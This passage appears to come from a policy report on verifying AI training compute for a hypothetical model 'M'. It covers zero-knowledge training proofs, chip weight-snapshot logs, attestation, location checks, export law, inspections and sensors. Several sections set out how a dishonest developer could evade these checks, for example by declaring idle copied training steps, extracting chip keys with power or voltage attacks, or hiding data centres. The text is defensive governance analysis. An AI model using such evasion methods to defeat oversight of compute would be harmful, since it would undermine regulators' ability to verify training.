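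A provider who cheats in a single stretch still has a 95 per cent chance that the verifiers don't pick it. To deter this, Su and colleagues require a deposit that the provider loses if caught, and they assume that the provider cares about money. In their example, a deposit of about $493 was enough. M's developer would instead risk losing access to a market, and a government that wanted to hide its chips might accept that risk.

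### Proving a run without repeating it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not have to re-run the computation. The prover writes the computation as a very long list of small equations, which all hold only if the prover did every step correctly. Cryptographic methods then turn the list into a short proof. They encode the values so that a single error would show up almost anywhere the verifier looked, so a few random checks are enough. Checking the proof takes far less work than doing the computation. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the developer can keep its data and weights private.

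To cover a whole training run, the prover can combine many proofs into one. After the first step, each proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so the final proof stays short however long the run was.

Making the proof is the step that takes the most compute. The usual proof systems work with exact whole numbers, whereas AI chips routinely round their results. Developers of these systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, and replace some functions with approximations. As a result, the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that chips normally perform.

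Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves full training steps, including the backward calculation of the weight changes. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images for a simplified image classifier with 10 million weights, and the proof was 1.36 MB. Their own method took 6 seconds for training and auditing together.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove when the developer uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared procedure and a committed dataset. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so a thousand steps would take five to nine hours. The verifier can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. The method's approximations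 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent. VeriLoRA, a similar system, took about 250 seconds per step on a model with 13 billion weights, most of them frozen.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove one step | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training | 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion, mostly frozen | About 250 s | Not given |
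| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | Not given | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB |

M has 20,000 times as many weights as Kaizen's classifier. At 6 operations per weight per image, Kaizen's step takes about 10^9 operations. The true count is higher, because image classifiers reuse their weights many times within an image. Even if it were a thousand times higher, proving M's 2×10^25 operations at Kaizen's speed would take around a billion years, or about a thousand years with a million provers working in parallel. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a frontier run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as training it. For M, that is 4 billion chips running for 90 days. The August 2026 edition of *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concluded that verifiable training lags far behind what state-of-the-art models would need.

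### A proposal for frontier runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs comes from how existing systems work. Their design proves only samples of the training run and checks the chips' actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, including rounding.

The developer publishes a commitment to its training procedure, data and starting weights. During training, the chips hash several intermediate results in every layer at every step, and link the hashes into a chain. Once a section of the chain is fixed, an auditor picks a random step and random entries within it. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats that step on its own chips, and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs. If an error affects 1 per cent of the entries, checking 4,605 of them would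 miss it only about once in 10^20 tries.

That figure applies only to the results the auditor picks. As with sampled replays, the developer could still cheat in steps nobody challenges, so the auditor's confidence in the whole run depends on how many steps it samples.

Proofs can also enforce a limit on compute. The developer commits to a maximum number of operations, and each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum. A country with a threshold of 10^26 operations could require this for any declared run.

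Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, which they put at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, based on a test of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The system has not been built. They expect a working version to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems.

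They consider the riskiest problem to be proving the backward calculation for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. That seems to conflict with Kaizen's proof for a model with 10 million weights, unless they mean proving the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. The first version would also exclude mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, so it could not have covered DeepSeek-V3. It would cover M only if M had a simpler design.

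The hashes alone would not be enough, because a developer could invent consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. The design therefore puts a device owned by the auditor on the network cables between servers to record hashes of the traffic. The device can't monitor messages between chips in the same server.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

If these problems were solved and M's developer could prove every step from the random start to the weights file at the border, the importing state would know that the declared procedure, applied to the committed data, leads to M. As with proof-of-learning, it still wouldn't know which chips did the work. OVIG doesn't show this either, by design, since the ten chips that set its limits include three Blackwell workstation cards and AMD's MI300X.

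Exact replay could come closer to testing the chip claim. Srivastava and colleagues found that, with repeatable settings, runs on the same type of chip gave identical weights and runs on different types did not. The state could therefore take a checkpoint, repeat a stretch of training on its own Hopper chips without a rounding log, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint bit for bit. If the original run used Blackwell chips, the result might well not match.

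That test would only work if the developer had used repeatable settings from the start, and Srivastava and colleagues did not try it on Hopper and Blackwell chips. A developer could also program Blackwell chips to add numbers in the order that a Hopper chip would, though this would slow them down somewhat. Rounding logs and tolerances remove the differences that this test relies on, so the state would have to choose which kind of record to ask for.

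A proof also can't show where the inputs came from. A document written by a secret parent model has a hash that looks like any other, so a valid proof of M's training run would leave the parent hidden. A seed derived from the data would show that M's weights were freshly initialized, but the parent would still influence M through the text.

A correct proof also doesn't show that the chips did as much work as it counts. A developer could train M for 30 days, then set the learning rate to zero and declare another 60 days of steps on one repeated batch. The weights would stop changing, so in a simple set-up every step would have the same inputs and results. The developer could compute one step and copy it, and each copy would be mathematically valid. A state that could read the training settings would notice, but in the 2026 proposal the settings are private. The Hopper chips that were supposedly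 training M for those 60 days could have been training another model. The auditor's network device might detect that the copied steps had produced no traffic. Otherwise, the state would need a record of what the chips were doing at the time.

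## Logs and signatures made by the chips

Chips could keep their own record of a training run. In Shavit's 2023 design for monitoring large runs, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, would periodically take a fingerprint of the weights the chip is working on.

### Fingerprints of the weights in memory

During training, each chip holds an up-to-date shard of the model in its memory. In Shavit's design, the firmware pauses the chip at random moments, copies the shard to the developer's own storage and computes its hash. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each pause. The firmware then stores the hash in on-chip memory that no other software can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only when the server confirms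 receipt.

An inspector who later reads the hash can ask the developer for the shard that produced it, and only the original shard will match. The developer must also supply a training transcript that leads to that shard, and the verifier replays parts of the transcript to check it. This links a particular chip to a particular training run, which a transcript alone can't do. If a Blackwell chip's log contains a hash that only M's transcript explains, the importing state knows that the chip worked on M.

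Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. On M's 8,000 chips, that comes to 800 snapshots a day, or one every 108 seconds. Chips in a large run wait for one another, so pausing one for a snapshot can stall the rest. If every pause stalled the whole run for one second, M's training would take about 1 per cent longer.

The firmware also has to find the weights, because different training programs put them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory, so that an inspector can work out later where the weights were. A stricter option is for the chip to run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, much as Apple controls which apps run on an iPhone.

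AI chips can do other work, such as climate modelling, that produces no weights for the developer to explain. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI work, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. The verifier could then rule out violations only on the chips that the developer allows it to monitor.

The transcripts are the hardest part. The developer has to keep one for every run, including small experiments, because a shard alone doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one. A dishonest developer could claim that a shard was just the random starting values, or invent a harmless run that ends in the same numbers. Forging a transcript is also easier for the developer, who has the true one to work from, than for the thief that proof-of-learning was meant to stop. Shavit left open the problem of designing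 a provably secure check. As a partial defence, the firmware could log a commitment to the data and settings before training starts. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't need to inspect every chip, because one incriminating log entry is enough. Suppose a share f of the developer's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those chips has a probability p of holding an entry that gives the run away. If inspectors pick n chips at random, the probability that they find at least one such entry is

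1 − (1 − fp)^n

Suppose M's developer has 100,000 chips and trained M on 8,000 of them, all Blackwell chips, so f is 0.08. If p is 0.9, inspecting 60 chips gives about a 99 per cent chance of finding the evidence, and inspecting 31 gives the 90 per cent chance that Shavit aims for. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip reaches p = 0.9 after 23 days of training. Over M's 90 days of training, one snapshot every 39 days would be enough to reach the same p, and would cut the time lost to pauses by about three-quarters.

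Inspectors need fewer inspections if they know which type of chip to look for. If the fleet contains 20,000 Blackwell chips and the state only wants to know whether any of them trained M, inspectors can ignore the rest. The share f then rises to 0.4, and 11 inspections give a 99 per cent chance of detection.

Small violations are much harder to catch. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips took part, 60 inspections would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding evidence, and a 90 per cent chance would require more than 2,500 inspections.

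Shavit's own figures assume that the developer spreads a run over a full year to use as few chips as possible. A run of 9.9×10^24 operations would then need only 314 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of a fleet of 100,000. Within a 30-day period, each has a 95 per cent chance of logging a snapshot, and the formula gives 771 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. For other runs and fleets, the numbers of inspections a year are:

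| Size of the run (operations) | Fleet of 1,000 chips | Fleet of 100,000 | Fleet of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1×10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9×10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10^26 | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Spreading the run over more time and fewer chips barely helps the developer avoid detection, because inspectors have more chances to sample each chip. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as one fleet. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

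A limit on compute complicates the calculation because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's method therefore only guarantees detection of runs at least twice as large as the limit. For the EU's 10^25 threshold, that means 2×10^25, which is what M's developer declared. The verifier can correct for this by setting its own threshold at half the legal one. A ban on a type of chip doesn't have this problem, because any snapshot of M on a Blackwell chip is evidence of a violation.

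An inspection can take place at the data centre or at a neutral site, since the servers are easy to remove. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one requested. A match also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the log and looks for physical tampering. These checks depend on the verifier having a complete list of chips.

### What a signed report contains

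Sending inspectors is expensive, and verifiers could do some of the same checks remotely using chips that can sign messages. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, called remote attestation. It uses keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which draws on a report by the research institute RAND.

When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. It also computes hashes of the firmware and settings, called measurements. To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a new random number, which prevents the owner from sending an old report. The chip returns its measurements and that number, signed with a key that can be traced back to the one fused into the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the measurements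 with those of approved firmware.

A valid report establishes that a genuine chip of a certain model exists and runs certain software. This is far more direct evidence of the chip model than a pattern in spare rows of weights, which can't distinguish a B200 from a B300. But it doesn't show what the chip computed. M's developer could keep 8,000 genuine Hopper chips idle in one hall, collect a valid report from each every hour, and train M on Blackwell chips next door.

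A stronger report would cover the training program, which requires a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. If the measured software inside it trained the model and computed the hash of the weights, the signature would cover the training as well as the chip. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single process, while its newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine and could in principle contain a server's entire training program.

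In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Ansari reports that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, and that Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. This may no longer be true of newer chips. If it is still true of Hopper, M's declared hardware could attest to small jobs but not to a run on 8,000 chips.

A state relying on the signature also has to trust the chipmaker. For Hopper chips, that means trusting Nvidia's keys and firmware, and for chips made by a Chinese company, it would mean trusting that company. Shavit worries that a chipmaker could collude with the developer and hide a way to switch the logging off. He suggests that chips use security components with published designs, which suspicious governments can examine themselves. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to integrate one such component,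 called Caliptra.

### Tying a report to a weights file

A signed report is useful at the border only if it is attached to M's weights file. Software companies solve a similar problem with a bill of materials, a signed list of everything that went into a program. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training service that writes these lists for AI models.

A customer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but can't run its own code. The service trains the model in a sealed software container and hashes the data, settings, software environment and finished weights. It then signs a record linking the hashes. Anyone with the service's public key can check the record against the file.

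Writing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, which is 3 per cent of the shortest job and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest. The tests used a single gaming card, the RTX 3060, and the service handles only simple classification and prediction models. M's files would take longer to hash, but hashing 400 gigabytes of weights takes minutes, and M's run took 90 days.

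In this design, the service signs the record instead of the chip, so the buyer has to trust whoever runs the service. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. The service signs every record with the same key, so anyone who stole that key could sign a false record for any model. The service accepts only approved procedures because a customer who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. Leading developers would find this restriction hard to accept because they rely on custom training software.

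A trusted execution environment could relax that restriction, and Vandendriessche and colleagues designed the record so that hardware signatures can be added later. For M, the bill of materials could include each chip's signed report alongside the hash of each checkpoint. A data centre could also replace the random number in the attestation request with the checkpoint's hash, so that the chip's signature covers both the report and the hash. This would show that the chip signed after the checkpoint existed, but a Hopper chip can sign the hash of a checkpoint that Blackwell chips computed. The signature proves more only if trusted software on the chip computed the hash from the chip's own memory, which is why Shavit gives that job to the firmware.

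Some existing systems partly solve this problem. AICert uses a security chip on the server to record what the machine loaded at start-up, and binds those records to hashes of the training data and the finished weights. It supports only further training of existing models, inside one fixed software container, and records little of what happens during training. Atlas logs each step from inside Intel's TDX to a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards.

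*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes that recipients use such records in an automated gate, which would check the signatures and claims attached to a model file before the model enters a company's systems. The gate can admit, block or quarantine a model, and it quarantines those with incomplete evidence. The paper includes a plan to measure the delay the gate would cause but reports no results, so the published overheads cover only small jobs.

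Models built on other models need more than one record. AIBoMGen covers a single training job and leaves linking several records to future work. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* finds that existing standards for signed records can't represent a model with several parents from different organisations. If M started from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even a flawless bill of materials for M's own training wouldn't record the Blackwell chips used to train its base model.

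### When the owner is the suspect

Nvidia designed its attestation for cloud customers who want protection from other customers and from the provider's software. The design assumes nobody will attack the chip with laboratory tools. The RAND report, as quoted by Ansari, concludes that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". However, M's developer, or the company that rents it the chips, may have them in its own building for years.

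A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, so an attacker who measures it while the chip signs messages may be able to work out its signing key. A brief dip in voltage at the right moment can make a chip skip a security check. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX with these two kinds of attack. With more expensive equipment, an attacker can open the chip and read signals from its wires or cut and reroute its circuits. In the Hopper design, the main processor's trusted environment checks the AI chip's report, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's hardware could undermine evidence about Nvidia's chips.

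If M's developer stole the key of one Hopper chip, an ordinary computer with that key could sign reports as that chip while the real work ran on Blackwell. But each chip has its own key, so the developer would have to steal thousands of them to fake a whole cluster.

Ansari argues that even a government with a semiconductor laboratory couldn't afford to probe thousands of chips one by one. A hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger, because it would be present in every chip. A software flaw that could be exploited on every chip of a generation would be nearly as bad, and exploiting it might leave no physical marks.

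Random sampling makes physical attacks less attractive. In the example with 8,000 offending chips in a fleet of 100,000, the developer would have to tamper with about 7,800 of the 8,000 to suppress their logs, without leaving marks an inspector could see, to bring the chance of detection by 60 inspections below 10 per cent.

Shavit and Ansari both aim to make tampering detectable rather than to prevent it entirely. Shavit expects most physical attacks to damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has a tamper-evident package. Some proposed designs would also erase the keys or permanently disable the chip when they detect an intrusion, but Ansari cites an estimate that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

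If the suspect owns the chips, a remote report can therefore help decide where to send inspectors, but can't replace them. The report is much stronger evidence when the chips belong to a cloud provider that has no interest in hiding M's origins. To fake it, M's developer would have to corrupt the provider or break into its machines, and the provider's other customers would also have reason to care whether the attestation is secure.

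### How ready the hardware is

These schemes need security features that many older chips lack. For some of those chips, Shavit suggests permanently attaching the chip to an ordinary processor that can sign reports and do the logging. As newer chips replace them, the old ones will matter less. Until then, a developer could train on old chips, or less efficiently on consumer ones, so the system can reliably detect only runs too large for all such hardware combined.

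Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing AI and rated how close each was to use. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings most relevant to M are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation based on features already on sale | Near-term |
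| Attestation that resists a government with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Proof of what a chip computed, from a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D |
| Weight snapshots checked against training transcripts | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Location checks based on response times, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
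| Training that starts only with several governments' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Ansari alone made these judgements from published work, choosing the more pessimistic rating when sources disagreed. Still, it is hard to dispute that the nearly ready mechanisms can show whether a chip is genuine or where it is, while those that would show what it trained don't exist yet.

Counting operations would be especially valuable for laws based on training compute. If every chip in a known fleet kept a reliable count, the total would be an upper limit on the compute used to train any model on that fleet. The H100 already has counters for operations, data traffic and power use, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware.

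One alternative spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which counts down its own allowance of work. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up only 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough, because each circuit would also need protection against attacks that measure its power use or lower its voltage.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such counting, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the counters would be common between 2032 and 2035.

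### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are further along, partly because US politicians want to use them to stop chip smuggling. Usually, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the signed number back within two milliseconds of sending it, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, so it can't be in China.

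A smuggler can delay the chip's answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could leave a copy of the key on a computer in Kuala Lumpur and move the chip elsewhere.

Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The location estimates are imprecise because signals travel through cables more slowly than light in a vacuum, and the cables rarely run straight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

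Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a tool of this kind. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. The system estimates the chips' location from this data and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but only the last two have the cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine. M's declared Hopper chips would therefore give weaker evidence than the Blackwell chips that its developer denies using.

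On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the company's reason as combating possible smuggling and diversion. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. It hasn't given a start date or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

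The requirement would affect the Malaysian data centres from which Chinese firms can rent Blackwell chips, but not a smuggler who never installs the program. A chip in the right place can still train M for a customer in China, because its location doesn't reveal who is using it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the US Commerce Department require some way of checking that exported AI chips haven't been diverted. Its supporters said that the technology existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him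 they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose response-time checks or accept only periodic audits at the customer's site. In early December, the bill cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the bill was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the text had changed little.

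The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal experience, calculates in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. Shavit's sampling has the same weakness if the owner learns in advance which chips the inspectors will pick and has time to replace or repair them.

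The bill would also require reports to the Commerce Department when a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering or spoofing. The committee's version allows but doesn't require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. Inspectors would need a record like that to draw their sample from.

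## Inspections, power use and chip inventories

Even if every chip in the developer's data centre kept a perfect log, the importing state would still have to find out whether there was a second data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that drew on interviews with 18 experts, divides the search for undeclared compute into two tasks. The verifier has to account for the time of the chips it knows about and establish that the developer has no others. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which includes M.

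A dishonest developer will train its model wherever the checks are weakest. If the state would catch 90 per cent of violations in known data centres but only 20 per cent in hidden ones, the developer would use a hidden one. It could also split the training between known and hidden sites, so that each part looked too small to matter.

According to the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), verifiers usually approach the second task by starting from what the other side declares and then looking separately for omissions. Because the supply of chips is finite, every chip they account for also leaves fewer for a secret project. Secret chip production would undermine this count, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the making of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines needed to print them.

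Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to cover both tasks on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They class satellite images, cameras and searches for hidden clusters as supplements, because a determined state could evade them even if the verifier did everything right.

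### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. Hidden sites are hard to find, and several sites can increasingly work as one, whereas only a few companies make the chips. The verifier first locates each chip, either at the factory or by checking an owner's declaration, and then makes sure nobody moves it unnoticed.

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until the owner destroys them. Identity numbers that are hard to copy would make it difficult to swap one chip for another. If M's developer had secretly sold or moved 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, a random check of 230 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

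A missing chip shows that the register is wrong, but not how the chip was used. Over 90 days, 1,000 missing Hopper chips running at a third of their top speed could do about 2.6×10^24 operations, or an eighth of M's declared compute. Under a threshold rule, the state could add that to the declared total and check whether the sum crossed the threshold. Under a ban on Blackwell chips, using 1,000 missing Blackwells would break the rule however little compute they added.

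Chips already in circulation are harder to register because their starting points are unknown. Baker and colleagues think that many owners' holdings could be confirmed retroactively. They would also consider exempting people who own only a few chips, which would limit the burden but leave a gap in the register. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds by modelling that developers could spread large training runs over many small sites at extra cost, and recommends compulsory registration for clusters above set levels of computing power or memory. Harack and colleagues describe the best consumer graphics cards as nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Registering these cards would mean tracking the property of people who play computer games, but exempting them would leave a similar gap.

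Governments may also refuse to reveal where their military chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting these chips in data centres built inside shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container and fit monitoring equipment, and the owner could then move the container to a secret location. The verifier could still tell whether anyone had opened it or removed the chips. The idea needs more research.

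### Inspectors, cameras and seals

The least technical way to check a chip register is to visit data centres, where inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments allowed it.

Arms control offers a precedent for inspections, though it took time to develop. Until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear agreements from outside, with satellites and other intelligence. That treaty allowed inspectors onto missile bases, and the verification protocol of the next major agreement, in 1991, was 500 pages long. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how individual tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency might serve AI agreements.

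Harack and colleagues expect data centres to be easier to open to inspectors than missile bases. An inspector walking between the racks would see the building's layout, equipment and cables, which the visit is meant to check, but could not read a model's weights by looking at a server. The risk rises if the owner keeps military equipment in the same building, so they advise states to house it separately.

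Inspectors would do most of their work at the beginning, when they would compare the building with its plans, identify the equipment and trace its connections. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks designs during construction to rule out hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues think the same practice could stop a developer from concealing a cluster inside a declared data centre. After that, cameras would monitor the exits, and seals or other tamper-evident fittings would show whether anyone had opened the equipment. Inspectors would return when the operator needed to replace hardware, and for random visits. They could also demand to see a particular site, which is known in arms control as a challenge inspection. States can abuse the right to demand these inspections to enter places unrelated to the agreement, so negotiators would have to limit it.

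There are far too many chips to inspect each one often. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, inspecting all of those once within a year would take 3,760 inspectors, more than 13 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Random sampling makes the job manageable, but each sampled chip then has to represent many others.

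Inspectors learn this way that the hall contains 8,000 Hopper chips and no hidden Blackwells, but not whose program the chips ran last month. If M's developer finished training M before the first visit, inspectors would also learn little about M from a count, because the developer could have replaced the hardware since then.

### Power and heat

To learn how busy the chips were, the verifier could attach sensors that record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of undeclared work: the declared job appears to have run more slowly than necessary, the chips used more power than the job required, or the detailed pattern of their activity doesn't match the job.

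The first of these would work as follows for M. The declared 2×10^25 operations are 32 per cent of what 8,000 Hopper chips could do in 90 days at top speed. If the state's engineers conclude that a competent team should have reached 40 per cent with a model like M, the run would have needed only about 72 days. At the same efficiency, the remaining 18 days are enough for roughly 5×10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek declared for V3.

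The developer might reply that its software was simply less efficient than the state assumed. That would be hard to disprove, since even V3's detailed declaration was consistent with utilisation anywhere from 17 to 33 per cent. Baker and colleagues list how to work out the best achievable speed, and the power use that goes with it, among the questions that still need research. Sensors could show whether the chips were idle or under heavy load during those 18 days. If they were under heavy load, the state would have a reason to ask for records of that period.

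Sensors help to account for all the hours but can't establish that the declared job was the one that ran, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-runs of random pieces of that job on hardware the verifier trusts. Power readings alone are a poor guide to the type of work. Harack and colleagues write that even detailed readings from inside a data centre can't yet reliably reveal what its chips are computing, even when the operator isn't trying to disguise it.

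Putting a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but its larger measurement errors could hide more undeclared work. Baker and colleagues accept that this layer of verification suits rules under which a small fraction of undeclared work does no harm. For a ban on a type of chip, the sensor readings matter less than an inspector's count of the chips.

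### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so a verifier can also look for undeclared work in the network traffic. A device called a tap copies a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared job should have produced. A second training run would add messages that don't match the declared job.

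The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it can detect. But manufacturers often build the fastest links into the same package as the chips and keep the designs private, so tapping those links would mean redesigning hardware. Taps further out are easier to fit but miss data that stays inside a server. They are also useless if the data is encrypted and the developer withholds the key.

A tap could easily be used to spy on the developer. To reassure the developer, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design, and that the developer scan the devices and take some apart. The verifier would seal the devices and inspect a random sample for tampering. These precautions are difficult because the two sides may not trust each other's factories.

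Scher and Thiergart describe a way to restrict the traffic instead of reading it. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text to users, but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. If M's developer claimed that it used its other chips only to answer customers' questions, an inspector could test the claim by checking the cables, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit will become less effective if developers learn to train well with less communication, and it wouldn't show what the chips did before the inspectors arrived.

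### Sites that nobody declared

Sensors and taps only monitor the data centres where they are installed, so a verifier also has to find any undeclared ones and can start by looking at electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 8,000 of them need 5.6 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Harack and colleagues think that power grid data could expose data centres a country hasn't declared, although it would reveal almost nothing about the work done there.

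Grid data is sensitive. The two sides could enter their figures into a secure computer that reports only whether the figures are consistent. Even then, a state that chose its questions cleverly might work out where its rival's main power loads are. The rival might also learn from those questions how much the state already knew.

Satellite and aerial photographs, including infrared images that show heat, can help identify suspicious buildings and are suited to finding large sites and estimating their size. A 5.6-megawatt cluster like M's would be much easier to miss than the giant data centres now in the news, and the developer could house it in a building with some other obvious purpose. Images also can't show which generation of chip a building contains or who is using the chips.

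Hiding a site tends to create other evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer that put a data centre under water to avoid satellites would have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one. Suppliers of specialised equipment and accountants also keep records. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated the cost of V3. At that price, renting 8,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $35 million, which an auditor could look for in the developer's accounts. The developer could forge the documents, but its finance staff would then know about the fraud. An auditor can also check whether declared work makes sense for the company. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

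### People who know

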